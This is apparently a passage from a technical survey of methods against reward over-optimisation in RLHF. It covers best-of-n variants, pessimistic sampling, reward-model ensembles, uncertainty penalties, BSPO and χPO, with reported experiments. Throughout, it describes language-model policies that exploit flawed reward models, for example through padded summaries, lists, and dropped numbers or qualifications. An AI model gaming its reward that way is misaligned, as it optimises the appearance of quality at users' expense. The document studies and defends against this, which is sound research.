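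In a first experiment, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 answers to a single prompt and made the true reward fall as the proxy reward rose among the top-scoring answers. When the two rewards disagreed on only the top 5% of answers, soft best-of-$n$ with a well-chosen $\lambda$ gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-$n$ at about 50 samples or more.

A more realistic experiment used small reward models with 44 million parameters, trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labelled by a gold model. The reward models scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. Where the gold score rose and then fell, tuning $n$ or $\lambda$ found the peak. Where the proxy was harmful from the start, sampling from the reference policy without selection worked best.

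These results show that the peak can be worth finding, but they are partly a result of how $n$ was chosen, since someone who picks $n$ by its gold score will do at least as well on that score as someone who samples too much. HedgeTune needs true scores only once, for calibration, so a developer could pay for an expensive judge at that stage. In the three-action problem, though, 100 calibration answers may again contain no C, and the true reward then appears to rise with every extra sample.

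### Pessimistic sampling

With best-of-$n$, a developer cannot search more widely for good answers without also finding more of the proxy's errors. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, bound its regret against a comparison policy by

$$R_{\max}\frac{C\log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon)}{n}+\sqrt{n\,\varepsilon^2},$$

up to a constant and for large enough $n$. Here $\varepsilon^2$ is the proxy's mean squared error under the reference policy, while $R_{\max}$ and $C$ are the reward range and coverage coefficient, as in the earlier regret bound. The first term shrinks as sampling finds more good answers, while the second grows as it finds more errors. Even with the best $n$, the regret can be of order $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, while the lowest regret that any method can guarantee is of order $\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $C$ near one, the first is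 nearly five times the second, ignoring constants.

Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, reaches the lower rate by sampling from the policy

$$\pi(a)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,\max\!\left(0,\frac{\tilde R(a)-\tau}{b}\right),$$

which is the exact optimum for a chi-squared penalty without the square root. The user chooses the strength $b$, and the algorithm does the rest:

1. Draw $n$ answers from the reference policy and score them.
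2. Find the threshold $\tau$ at which the weights on the right average to one over these answers.
3. Go through the answers in random order, accepting each with a probability proportional to its weight, and return the first one accepted.

Extra samples bring the result closer to this policy instead of pushing it towards the proxy's maximum, so for a fixed $b$ the guarantee holds for every sufficiently large $n$. Roughly $R_{\max}/b$ samples are enough. Sampling the KL optimum in the same way can take about $e^{R_{\max}/b}$ samples, which is 22,000 instead of 10 when $R_{\max}/b$ is 10.

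In the three-action problem, $\varepsilon$ is 0.8 and the coverage coefficient of "always B" is about 2, so the theoretical choice of $b$ is about 0.56. The resulting policy picks C 5.4% of the time and has a true reward of 0.64, however many samples the user draws. Best-of-4 does slightly better at 0.70, but best-of-100 falls to −2.8. Below $b\approx0.27$, the pessimistic policy also does worse than the reference. The regret guarantee is not very informative here, because its main term is about 1.1 and even the reference policy has a regret of only 0.555 relative to "always B".

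Huang, Block and colleagues tested the method on school mathematics (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH), and the mathematics and chemistry parts of MMLU, a general knowledge test. They generated 20,000 answers per question and compared the two methods with a budget of 8,192. The table gives the percentage improvement in accuracy over the base model, Phi-3-Mini:

| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-n | GSM8K, pessimism | MMLU, best-of-n | MMLU, pessimism | MATH, best-of-n | MATH, pessimism |
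|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4B) | −5.6 | 0.9 | −5.6 | −0.7 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Gemma (2B) | 4.1 | 5.6 | 7.6 | 14.3 | 15.4 | 18.4 |
| Llama (3B) | 12.1 | 12.0 | 25.4 | 24.5 | 41.7 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM (7B) | 13.1 | 12.4 | 16.2 | 21.1 | 21.7 | 26.7 |

Pessimism's clearest benefit is on GSM8K with the weakest reward model, where best-of-$n$ did worse than the base model and pessimism did not. Pessimism had the higher average in eight of the twelve comparisons, but many of the differences are not statistically significant. The comparison also favours pessimism, because Huang, Block and colleagues chose the best $b$ for pessimism but left best-of-$n$ at 8,192 samples instead of choosing an $n$ at which it does better.

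The small differences are consistent with the theory. Best-of-$n$ reaches nearly the optimal rate if no answer is much more likely under the comparison policy than under the reference. When answers are either right or wrong, the best policy can spread its probability over all the correct answers in proportion to the reference, so this condition is no stricter than average coverage. Huang, Block and colleagues expect a larger advantage on tasks with finer grades, such as judging whole proofs. For a fixed $b$, accuracy barely fell as the number of samples grew, while the accuracy of best-of-$n$ peaked and then declined with the weakest reward model on GSM8K. This supports the theory more directly than the small differences do.

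The pessimistic policy still relies on the proxy's ranking. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) changes that ranking by subtracting a penalty from the proxy scores of answers that look unusual for the reference policy, then applies ordinary best-of-$n$. This prevents reward hacking if the penalty is large for overrated answers and small for good ones. In the three-action problem, C's penalty would have to exceed B's by more than 2 points to put B first. Penalising unusual answers could work well here because C is rare and bad, but it would penalise an equally rare, brilliant answer just as heavily.

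## Reward-model ensembles and uncertainty penalties

A reward model learns from a fixed set of comparisons, but reinforcement learning soon produces answers unlike any in that set. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of this in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter language model with PPO and compared the proxy's preferences with a gold model's. The proxy and gold model agreed about 76% of the time when every token in an answer was a plausible continuation by the standards of the reward model's training data, but only 58% of the time when at least one token was implausible. Guessing would give 50%. Answers with implausible tokens became more common as training went on.

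This suggests lowering the scores of answers for which the reward model had little training data. According to *From Curiosity to Caution*, the lowered score should never exceed the true reward, and should stay close to it for good answers. The most direct way to find which scores to lower is to train an ensemble of several reward models and treat disagreement between them as a sign of missing data.

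### Combining the scores

If $R_1,\dots,R_k$ are the scores that $k$ reward models give an answer, the usual ways to combine them are

$$R_{\text{mean}}=\frac1k\sum_i R_i,\qquad R_{\text{worst}}=\min_i R_i,\qquad R_{\text{var}}=R_{\text{mean}}-\frac{\lambda}{k}\sum_i\left(R_i-R_{\text{mean}}\right)^2.$$

One reward model that greatly overrates an answer can raise the ensemble's mean score. The worst-case score, which is the lowest in the ensemble, avoids this if at least one model does not overrate the answer. The variance-penalised score is the mean minus a multiple of the variance between the models' scores.

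Suppose five reward models all give A a score of 0 and B a score of 1 in the three-action problem. The table shows two ways they might score C, whose true reward is −5:

| Five scores for C | Mean | Worst case | Variance-penalised (λ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 5, 4, 1, −1 | 3 | −1 | −0.4 |
| 3.2, 3.1, 3.0, 2.9, 2.8 | 3 | 2.8 | 2.99 |

When the models disagree, the mean still ranks C above B, but the lowest score and the variance-penalised score both correctly rank B above C. The lowest score still overrates C by 4 points, so a cautious score can be useful without being a valid lower bound on the true reward. When the models share the error, all three methods choose C, and the variance penalty would need a coefficient above 100 for B to score higher.

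*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) treats the three scores as special cases or approximations of one formula. In its robust form, the formula is

$$R_\eta=-\frac1\eta\log\Big(\frac1k\sum_i e^{-\eta R_i}\Big).$$

As $\eta$ approaches zero, this expression approaches the mean, and the first-order correction is $\eta/2$ times the variance. As $\eta$ grows, it approaches the worst case. It always lies between the mean and the worst case, so its value for the second set of scores never falls below 2.8, whatever $\eta$ is.

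Shared errors also make disagreement a misleading measure of risk. Let each model's error have mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between any two models' errors. Then

$$\text{squared error of the mean}=\sigma^2\Big(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{k}\Big),\qquad \text{expected disagreement}=\sigma^2(1-\rho)\Big(1-\frac1k\Big).$$

With five models and independent errors, the squared error of the ensemble's average is $0.2\sigma^2$ and the disagreement is $0.8\sigma^2$. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the squared error rises to $0.92\sigma^2$ and the disagreement falls to $0.08\sigma^2$. Judged by its disagreement, the ensemble then looks ten times as certain, even though its squared error is more than four times as large.

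Adding more reward models to an ensemble does not remove a bias they all share. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if the models are unbiased, the trained policy approaches the policy for the gold reward as the ensemble grows. If they share a bias, the trained policy approaches the one for the biased average reward instead.

### Five small reward models

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues used a policy with 1.4 billion parameters and a gold model with 7 billion. Most of their ensembles had five proxies with 44 million parameters each. All five started from the same pretrained network and learned from the same comparisons, generated from 46,000 prompts. They differed only in the starting values of the final scoring layer and in the order of the training data.

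With best-of-$n$ sampling and up to 12,500 answers per prompt, ensembles ended with a gold score about 30% higher than single reward models when the labels were clean, and about 75% higher when 25% of the labels were wrong. Optimising the ensemble's worst-case or variance-penalised score led to no over-optimisation, but optimising its plain mean eventually lowered the gold score when labels were noisy. The percentages are measured at the largest $n$, where a single model does badly, and would be smaller against a single model with a well-chosen $n$.

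Over-optimisation was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the two cautious scores reduced it but did not remove it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 stopped the decline in gold score without noticeably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered the final gold score considerably. The KL penalty could therefore be twenty times weaker with an ensemble, although the experimenters needed the gold model to find coefficients that worked.

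An ensemble of four reward models did clearly better than one of three, and a fifth model added little. Most values of the variance coefficient worked. With noisy labels, disagreement between the models grew to about 2.5 times its starting value during PPO on the ensemble's plain mean reward, but rose by only 20% with the variance penalty. The penalty therefore kept the policy away from answers on which the models disagreed, though it could not have done so for errors the models shared.

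### Pretraining seeds and fine-tuning seeds

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested whether reward models that start from the same pretrained network are too alike to form a useful ensemble. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five differed only in the random seed, which set their initial parameters and the sample of text they learned from. They then fine-tuned each model five times on preference data, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. One kind of ensemble combined reward models with different pretraining seeds, and the other combined reward models that shared a pretraining seed and differed only in the fine-tuning seed.

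On ordinary test data the 25 models were almost equally accurate. For the largest size, accuracy at judging summaries of Reddit posts was 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The models differed more clearly under optimisation. When one of them picked the best of 64 summaries, the mean score it assigned rose from 0.67 to 2.88. Models with the same pretraining seed gave the chosen summaries 2.63 on average, and models with a different pretraining seed gave them 2.35. An ensemble that varies only the fine-tuning seed therefore shows less than half as much disagreement as one that varies the pretraining seed.

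The next table shows how this affected reinforcement learning on a dialogue task. The proxies are the smallest reward models, the ensembles use the plain mean, and a much larger T5 model supplies the score:

| KL coefficient | Single reward model | Different fine-tuning seeds | Different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
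| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

With a strong KL penalty, ensembles make hardly any difference. They help most when the penalty is too weak, which is useful because the right coefficient is hard to know in advance. But even when the ensemble members had different pretraining seeds, the score fell once the coefficient dropped below 0.05. On the summarisation task with the same small models, the score fell from −0.34 to −0.82 as the coefficient went from 0.03 to 0.01.

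The larger T5 model was trained on the same preference data as the proxies, so it may share their errors. PaLM 2, a separate language model not trained on that data, also judged the ensembles' answers better but detected more reward hacking.

Eisenstein and colleagues then found five changes in behaviour that no ensemble had prevented. The share of assistants' answers written as lists rose to about half. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original. When the reward was factual accuracy, summaries of news articles became shorter and left out numbers. All the reward models in each ensemble scored these changes as improvements.

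Biased labels explain only some of these errors. In the summarisation data, people slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying, and training exaggerated both preferences. But in the dialogue data, lists made up about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers, so the labels did not favour lists. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the reward models in an ensemble can extrapolate in the same wrong direction when answers are far from the training data, so the ensemble underestimates its uncertainty.

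These results are less encouraging than those of Coste and colleagues, even though their models differed only in fine-tuning, which is the weaker kind of variation. The most likely reason is that Coste and colleagues used synthetic labels with random errors instead of human labels. Random errors have no consistent direction, so separate training runs may overfit them differently, whereas a human preference for longer summaries pushes every run the same way. The two studies also disagree about the plain mean, which over-optimised with noisy synthetic labels but was usually at or near the top with human ones. Combining the models' scores more cautiously than the mean does brings little benefit when the models share the remaining errors.

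Comparisons determine only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so each reward model can add its own constant to every score for that prompt. These constants affect both the minimum and the variance across the ensemble. The minimum, for example, depends partly on which model happened to have the lowest constant. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this with a small training penalty that keeps the sum of the two scores in each pair close to zero.

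### Averaging the weights

An ensemble of five reward models needs five times the memory and computation of a single model during training. In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) combine the models into one. They fine-tune several reward models from the same pretrained network with different data orders, learning rates and dropout rates, then average the corresponding parameters. Some versions also start each run from a different checkpoint of the earlier supervised training.

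Averaging the parameters of two neural networks normally produces nonsense. It works here because of a regularity called linear mode connectivity, which Ramé and colleagues confirmed for reward models. If two networks with parameters $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ share their pretraining, then for any $t$ between 0 and 1,

$$\text{Acc}\big((1-t)\phi_1+t\phi_2\big)\ \ge\ (1-t)\,\text{Acc}(\phi_1)+t\,\text{Acc}(\phi_2),$$

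where Acc is the accuracy on test comparisons. This is an observation about accuracy, and it implies nothing about the errors that an optimiser might find. They also report that averaging parameters removes much of what each run memorised from wrong labels, because each run memorises differently, while averaging scores preserves it.

On a summarisation task, a policy trained with WARM won 79.4% of comparisons against one trained with a single reward model, as judged by a separate preference model. Averaging the weights of ten models gave a higher peak than averaging those of two and delayed the later collapse but did not prevent it. The plot of these runs includes an ordinary ensemble of two models but none of six or ten, so it does not compare WARM with an ordinary ensemble at those larger sizes.

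WARM cannot use the most valuable source of diversity that Eisenstein and colleagues found, because parameter averaging requires shared pretraining. The averaged model also gives only one score, so there is no disagreement to penalise. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) keeps separate scores by putting three scoring layers on one shared network. In tests with a 1.3-billion-parameter policy, this reduced over-optimisation compared with ordinary PPO and needed little extra compute. But if the shared network doesn't represent the difference between a good answer and one that exploits the reward model, none of the three layers can detect it.

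### Uncertainty from a single reward model

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, need only one reward model. A reward model first turns a prompt and answer into a list of numbers, the features $e$, and then multiplies these by a list of weights to get the score. The method treats the features as reliable and asks how precisely the preference data determine the weights. With $M=cI+\sum ee^\top$, where the sum covers every answer in the preference data, $I$ is the identity matrix and $c$ is a small constant, their first theorem states that with high probability

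$$|R-\tilde R|\ \le\ b\sqrt{e^\top M^{-1}e}+\text{constant}.$$

The square root is small for answers that resemble the training data and large for answers with unusual features. The factor $b$ depends on the data and on how much confidence the user wants.

The training method, AdvPO, considers all weights within a distance $b$ of the fitted ones, as measured by $M$. At each stage it finds the weights that make the policy look worst compared with a set of reference answers, and improves the policy under those weights, with the usual KL penalty. A second theorem gives this worst case in closed form. It is the policy's proxy gain over the reference answers minus

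$$b\sqrt{g^\top M^{-1}g},$$

where $g$ is the difference between the policy's average features and those of the reference answers. Zhang and colleagues prove that this is less pessimistic than subtracting each answer's own uncertainty, because uncertainties in opposite directions can cancel in the average.

In the three-action problem, suppose each action has its own feature, and the preference data and reference answers both come from the reference policy. If the data contain $N$ answers and $c$ is negligible, $g^\top M^{-1}g$ equals $\chi^2/N$. Apart from the KL term, AdvPO then has the same objective as ORPO with a coefficient of $b/\sqrt N$.

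The coefficient therefore shrinks as data accumulate, which is right for chance errors but wrong for systematic ones. Suppose annotators like the trick C, so the proxy gives it 3 points however many comparisons they make. Then $b$ must be about 15 with 1,000 comparisons and about 150 with 100,000 to keep the true reward from falling below the reference policy's. In standard theory, the $b$ needed for chance errors grows slowly, if at all.

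Zhang and colleagues tested the uncertainty estimate with a proxy and policy of 7 billion parameters and a gold model of 13 billion. On both dialogue and summarisation, the estimate rose as the gap between proxy and gold scores widened. The disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter reward models did not rise consistently on summarisation, and using five such models did not help.

They then trained reward models on human preferences and compared the resulting policies, with GPT-4 and human labellers as judges. The table gives AdvPO's wins and losses in per cent, and the remainder are mostly ties:

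| AdvPO compared with | Dialogue, won / lost | Summaries, won / lost |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31 / 20 | 75 / 18 |
| PPO with reference answers | 35.5 / 25 | 55 / 39 |
| Ensemble of three 3B models | 43 / 30.5 | 77 / 20 |
| Subtracting each answer's own uncertainty | 36 / 24.5 | 67 / 30 |
| AdvPO without reference answers | 36.5 / 30.5 | 74 / 17 |

AdvPO beat every alternative, but on summaries much of its advantage comes from its high-quality reference answers. It beat a version of itself without them by about as much as it beat PPO. Comparing AdvPO with PPO that also has reference answers isolates the effect of the uncertainty penalty, and AdvPO won 55% of those comparisons and lost 39%. If the test used 100 summaries, as the whole-number percentages suggest, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in ten.

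Less pessimism does not always help either. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) derives a separate penalty for each answer. If the proxy's mean squared error over the reference policy's answers is at most $B$, its error on an answer with features $h$ is at most $\sqrt B\sqrt{h^\top\Sigma^{-1}h}$, where $\Sigma$ is the average of $hh^\top$ over those answers. Like ORPO's bound, this follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

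In the three-action problem, $\sqrt B$ is 0.8 and the penalty for C is $0.8/\sqrt{0.01}=8$, which is exactly how much the proxy overrates C. The penalised scores are −1.14 for A, −0.14 for B and −5 for C, so the policy always picks action B and earns the best possible true reward. Any value of $\sqrt B$ above about 0.23 gives the same result. But the separate penalty would also rule out a rare, excellent answer, and $B$ is as hard to estimate as $r$, because a small sample may contain no C.

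### Staying within the reward model's data

Dai and colleagues' own method, behaviour-supported policy optimisation (BSPO), does not change the scores of familiar answers but blocks unfamiliar ones. Their reward model keeps the part of the language model that predicts the next token, and learns both to score and to imitate the answers in the preference data. Its prediction $\beta(a\mid s)$ estimates how likely token $a$ is to follow text $s$ in those data.

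Training then gives a token the lowest possible value if $\beta(a\mid s)$ is zero, which means the token is unsupported. Otherwise the token's value is, as usual, the total proxy reward the policy can expect after choosing it. Neural networks never predict exactly zero, so the code treats a token as unsupported if its predicted probability is below 0.0001, and sets the value after that token to −15.

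Dai and colleagues prove that exact policy improvement with these values raises the proxy return at every step until it reaches the best policy that uses only supported tokens. True reward is sure to rise too only if the proxy is reliable on supported answers, and it still disagreed with the gold model on about a quarter of comparisons between them. In the three-action problem, C has a probability of 0.01, a hundred times the threshold, so BSPO would always pick C and earn −5.

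Checking tokens one at a time also allows unfamiliar combinations. If an answer consists of a hundred tokens that each have a probability of 1%, every token passes the test, even though the preference data would almost never contain that answer.

In the experiments, BSPO nevertheless reached the highest gold score with all three proxies, and its gold score kept rising while PPO, the KL penalty and ensembles of four models mostly over-optimised. The policy had 7 billion parameters, the gold model 8 billion, and the proxies between 774 million and 2.7 billion. BSPO also moved further from the reference policy in KL before any harm appeared. The number of unsupported tokens per answer stayed low with BSPO but rose sharply with the other methods as they began to over-optimise. This is consistent with the proposed mechanism but doesn't prove that unsupported tokens caused the decline in gold score.

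A second test used no gold model. Dai and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on an existing preference dataset and had GPT-4o compare the resulting policies with the starting one:

| Method | Win rate after 79 steps | Win rate after 158 steps |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 50.8% | 46.8% |
| Worst case of an ensemble | 53.2% | 51.8% |
| BSPO | 57.5% | 61.5% |

The published fractions imply about 250 prompts, which gives a standard error of about three percentage points. BSPO's final win rate is clearly above 50%, but the drop under PPO could be chance. The test is therefore good evidence that BSPO improves answers, but weaker evidence that it prevented over-optimisation.

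### Whether the uncertainty estimates are calibrated

An uncertainty penalty helps if it is larger for overrated answers than for good ones. A guarantee requires the penalty to be at least as large as the actual error on the answers the trained policy gives. The experiments mostly test the weaker requirement.

AdvPO's theorem assumes an infinitely wide network. It also includes an additive constant, which the method drops. Dropping it doesn't affect comparisons between two answers, but the worst-case score is then no longer a lower bound on the true reward. The intervals can also be too narrow, because the matrix $M$ counts each answer's features separately, while a comparison gives information only about the difference between two answers. If the two answers in every pair had the same length, the data would contain no information about how length affects reward, yet length would still count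 as well covered in $M$.

The evidence for ensembles is weaker. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes an experiment by Gleave and Irving, who trained an ensemble on resampled preference data and used the disagreement among its models to choose new comparisons for labelling. This worked no better than choosing at random, and disagreement was only weakly related to actual error. They attributed this partly to the models all starting from the same language model, a limitation that Eisenstein and colleagues later measured.

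*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) calibrates its uncertainty estimates with conformal prediction, which sets interval widths from errors on held-out data, and passes the uncertainty to GRPO. Conformal methods guarantee that the intervals contain the right value at a chosen rate, such as 95% of the time. But the standard guarantee is an average over data like the held-out set, and training changes the data. In the three-action problem, intervals that are correct for A and B and always wrong for C cover 99% of the reference policy's actions but none of the actions of a policy that always picks C.

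Larger reward models still have such blind spots. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters on pairs of a good answer and a version altered to exploit reward models. On average, the models scored the good answer higher 68% to 84% of the time, but every model did poorly on at least one type of alteration. The 20-billion-parameter model did worse than several smaller ones on most types. Since the models' weaknesses vary, an ensemble of unrelated models could correct some of them. But two models from different families both did poorly when the alteration removed an answer's cautious qualifications. They scored the good answer higher only 21% and 40% of the time, so averaging their scores would probably not have corrected the error.

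## Pessimism in offline preference optimisation

Ensembles and uncertainty penalties adjust the scores of a separate reward model, but many developers don't train one. They use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, to train the language model directly on a fixed set of comparisons. DPO has no separate proxy score to lower, so any pessimism has to be built into the training loss.

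### How DPO works

DPO uses the formula for the KL optimum in reverse. If a policy $\pi$ is the KL optimum for some reward, that reward must be

$$\tilde R(y)=\lambda\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+\text{constant},$$

where the constant is the same for every answer $y$ to a prompt. Every policy therefore implies a reward. DPO fits the implied reward to the comparisons with the loss that developers normally use to train reward models:

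$$-\sum\log\sigma\!\left(\lambda\log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)}-\lambda\log\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}\right),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Here $y^+$ is the preferred answer and $y^-$ is the rejected one. The loss assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers one answer to another is $\sigma$ applied to the first answer's reward minus the second's.

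The coefficient $\lambda$ restrains the policy less than the derivation suggests. If a pair appears in the data with only one label, its loss keeps falling as the gap between the two answers widens, whatever $\lambda$ is. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) adds that no theorem shows that lowering the DPO loss raises expected reward.

The loss also doesn't limit the probability of answers that are missing from the data. In the three-action problem, C has a 13% chance of never appearing in 100 comparisons between actions drawn from the reference policy. If C never appears, the loss depends only on the ratio of B's probability to A's, so a policy that picks C 1% of the time can have the same loss as one that picks it 99% of the time and earns a true reward of about −4.9.

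### Over-optimisation without a reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues measured over-optimisation in this kind of training. They trained Pythia language models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. Besides DPO, they tested IPO, which aims for a fixed gap between the two answers, and SLiC, which stops widening the gap at a set margin. They tried seven coefficients for each method and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

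With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence from the reference policy grew. The runs with weak penalties did best after about a quarter of the data and then got worse, so limiting training to one pass through the data does not reliably prevent over-optimisation. The smallest model over-optimised almost immediately, while the largest hardly over-optimised with IPO. The formula that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates well, but a quadratic in the square root of the KL divergence fitted them about as well.

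A developer could not have spotted the decline from the usual training statistics. With DPO and SLiC, neither the loss nor the accuracy of the implied reward was closely related to the win rate. With IPO, accuracy and win rate rose together only because larger models did better on both. Correcting for answer length did not prevent over-optimisation.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to the answers that the loss leaves unconstrained. They tested this in a small tree-shaped problem with a single comparison between two sequences of actions. All three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data, and both compared sequences became less likely. This result supports their explanation more directly than the summarisation runs do.

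### What coverage means

Coverage is how well the data represent a given policy's behaviour. When the answers in the data come from the reference policy, the coverage coefficient from the first section, $C_\pi=1+\chi^2(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$, measures this. A policy that samples only from the reference policy's best tenth of answers, in proportion to their probabilities under the reference policy, has a coefficient of 10, compared with about 2 for "always B" and 100 for "always C".

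Some regret bounds depend only on how well the data cover the good policy that the method is meant to match, while others depend on the worst-covered policy the method could have produced. Under the second kind of bound, matching "always B" takes about fifty times as much data, because training might otherwise have produced "always C".

The difference is large in language models. Suppose a candidate policy always writes the same 100-token answer, and the reference policy gives each token a probability of one half. The candidate's coverage coefficient is then $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, so a bound that requires every such policy to be covered is useless. The narrower requirement is easier to meet, but a policy that always writes one excellent answer may have an equally large coefficient. The theorem's guarantee is therefore useful only for matching policies that spread their probability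 over fairly common answers.

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Importance of Online Data* that offline methods like DPO need global coverage to converge to the optimal policy, while partial coverage is enough for online reinforcement learning. Their algorithm, HyPO, combines a DPO-type loss on the fixed comparisons with a KL penalty measured on new answers sampled from the policy. It did better than DPO in their experiments. In the three-action problem, when C is missing from the data, such a penalty would favour policies that keep C's probability near 1%.

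### Chi-squared preference optimisation

Huang and colleagues keep DPO's fixed dataset but change its link function, which converts a change in an answer's probability into an implied reward. If $z=\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, DPO uses $\log z$, while their method, χPO, uses

$$\phi(z)=z+\log z.$$

The loss becomes

$$-\sum\log\sigma\!\Big(\text{clip}\big[\lambda\,\phi(z^+)-\lambda\,\phi(z^-)\big]\Big),$$

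where the clip limits the difference to twice the range of the true reward in either direction. An answer that has become a hundred times as likely has an implied reward of $4.6\lambda$ under DPO and about $105\lambda$ under χPO. A policy can therefore make a rare answer common only by implying that its reward is very high.

This link corresponds to a penalty of $\lambda(\tfrac12\chi^2+D_{\text{KL}})$. The KL term is included because a chi-squared penalty alone can push probabilities to exactly zero, where the conversion between policy and reward fails.

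Suppose both methods fit the proxy from the three-action problem exactly. DPO then returns the KL optimum, whose results are already familiar, while χPO returns a more cautious policy:

| Coefficient λ | DPO: probability of C | DPO: true reward | χPO: probability of C | χPO: true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.8% | 0.167 | 2.5% | 0.483 |
| 0.5 | 49% | −2.02 | 4.3% | 0.494 |
| 0.25 | 98% | −4.90 | 8.1% | 0.438 |
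| 0.1 | 100% | −5.00 | 19% | −0.15 |

χPO does worse than the reference policy only at coefficients below about 0.26, compared with 2.2 for the KL optimum. It is therefore much less sensitive to the coefficient, but it still over-optimises when the coefficient is too small.

The regret bound follows in four steps:

1. With enough comparisons, the implied reward is accurate for answers drawn from the reference policy. Let $\varepsilon$ be the root-mean-square error in the difference between two such answers.
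2. For answers drawn from another policy $\pi$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the average error to about $\varepsilon\sqrt{C_\pi}$.
3. The trained policy is exactly optimal for its own implied reward minus the penalty.
4. The penalty on the trained policy grows with $\lambda C_\pi$, faster than the possible error $\varepsilon\sqrt{C_\pi}$. The error can therefore exceed the penalty by at most about $\varepsilon^2/\lambda$, however far the policy has moved.

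For any comparison policy $\pi^*$, this gives

$$J(\pi^*,R)-J(\hat\pi,R)\;\lesssim\;\varepsilon\sqrt{C_{\pi^*}}+\lambda C_{\pi^*}+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{\lambda}.$$

The middle term is the regret from caution, and the last is the regret from over-optimisation. Setting $\lambda=\varepsilon/\sqrt{C_{\pi^*}}$ balances them and gives the bound in the first section. A user who doesn't know the coverage can set $\lambda$ in proportion to $\varepsilon$, but the regret then grows with $C_{\pi^*}$ instead of $\sqrt{C_{\pi^*}}$.

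The theorem also assumes a limit $V_{\max}$ on the differences between implied rewards, and the protection depends heavily on this limit. If C is missing from the data, the χPO loss has many minimisers too, some of which nearly always pick C. The limit rules these out because it allows no answer to become more than roughly $V_{\max}/\lambda$ times as likely. Under DPO, the same limit would allow a factor of $e^{V_{\max}/\lambda}$. The clip in the loss applies only to pairs in the data, so it does not enforce the limit for missing answers.

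Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with an example that has four actions. Half the time, the reference policy picks a safe action with a reward of 0.5. It often picks a second action with a reward of 0, and rarely picks either of the other two, one of which has a reward of 1 and the other 0. Only two reward functions are possible, and they differ in which rare action has the reward of 1. If the data contain neither rare action, both reward functions fit equally well and the learner may choose the wrong one.

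With 100 comparisons and $\lambda=0.1$, DPO picks the worthless rare action 60% of the time and earns 0.30 less than "always safe". χPO picks it 3% of the time and earns 0.03 less. With its best coefficient, about 0.22, DPO earns 0.08 less, so tuning removes much of the gap at this sample size. In a version with two prompts, Huang and colleagues prove that even with the best coefficient, DPO's regret can shrink as slowly as $1/\log n$, while χPO's shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$.

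They also prove that if people's preferences don't follow any reward function, for example because the preferences are circular, no algorithm, including theirs, can guarantee good results from coverage of a single good policy alone.

### The χPO experiments

Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on the Reddit summarisation task, starting from a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters. GPT-4o compared the models' summaries with reference summaries for 512 posts. The table gives win rates with standard errors over three seeds:

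| Coefficient λ | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% ± 1.3 | 55.8% ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% ± 0.6 | 50.3% ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% ± 1.6 | 38.0% ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% ± 1.6 | 14.7% ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% ± 2.3 | 3.4% ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% ± 0.8 | 0.5% ± 0.2 |

χPO and DPO perform equally well at the standard coefficient of 0.05 and one training pass. χPO degrades far less with long training or a small coefficient, as the theory predicts. But it adds a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty, so the same coefficient does not necessarily constrain both methods equally. Part of χPO's advantage may come from staying closer to the reference policy. DPO with a coefficient above 0.05 might also have held up over four passes, but the experiment did not include such a run.

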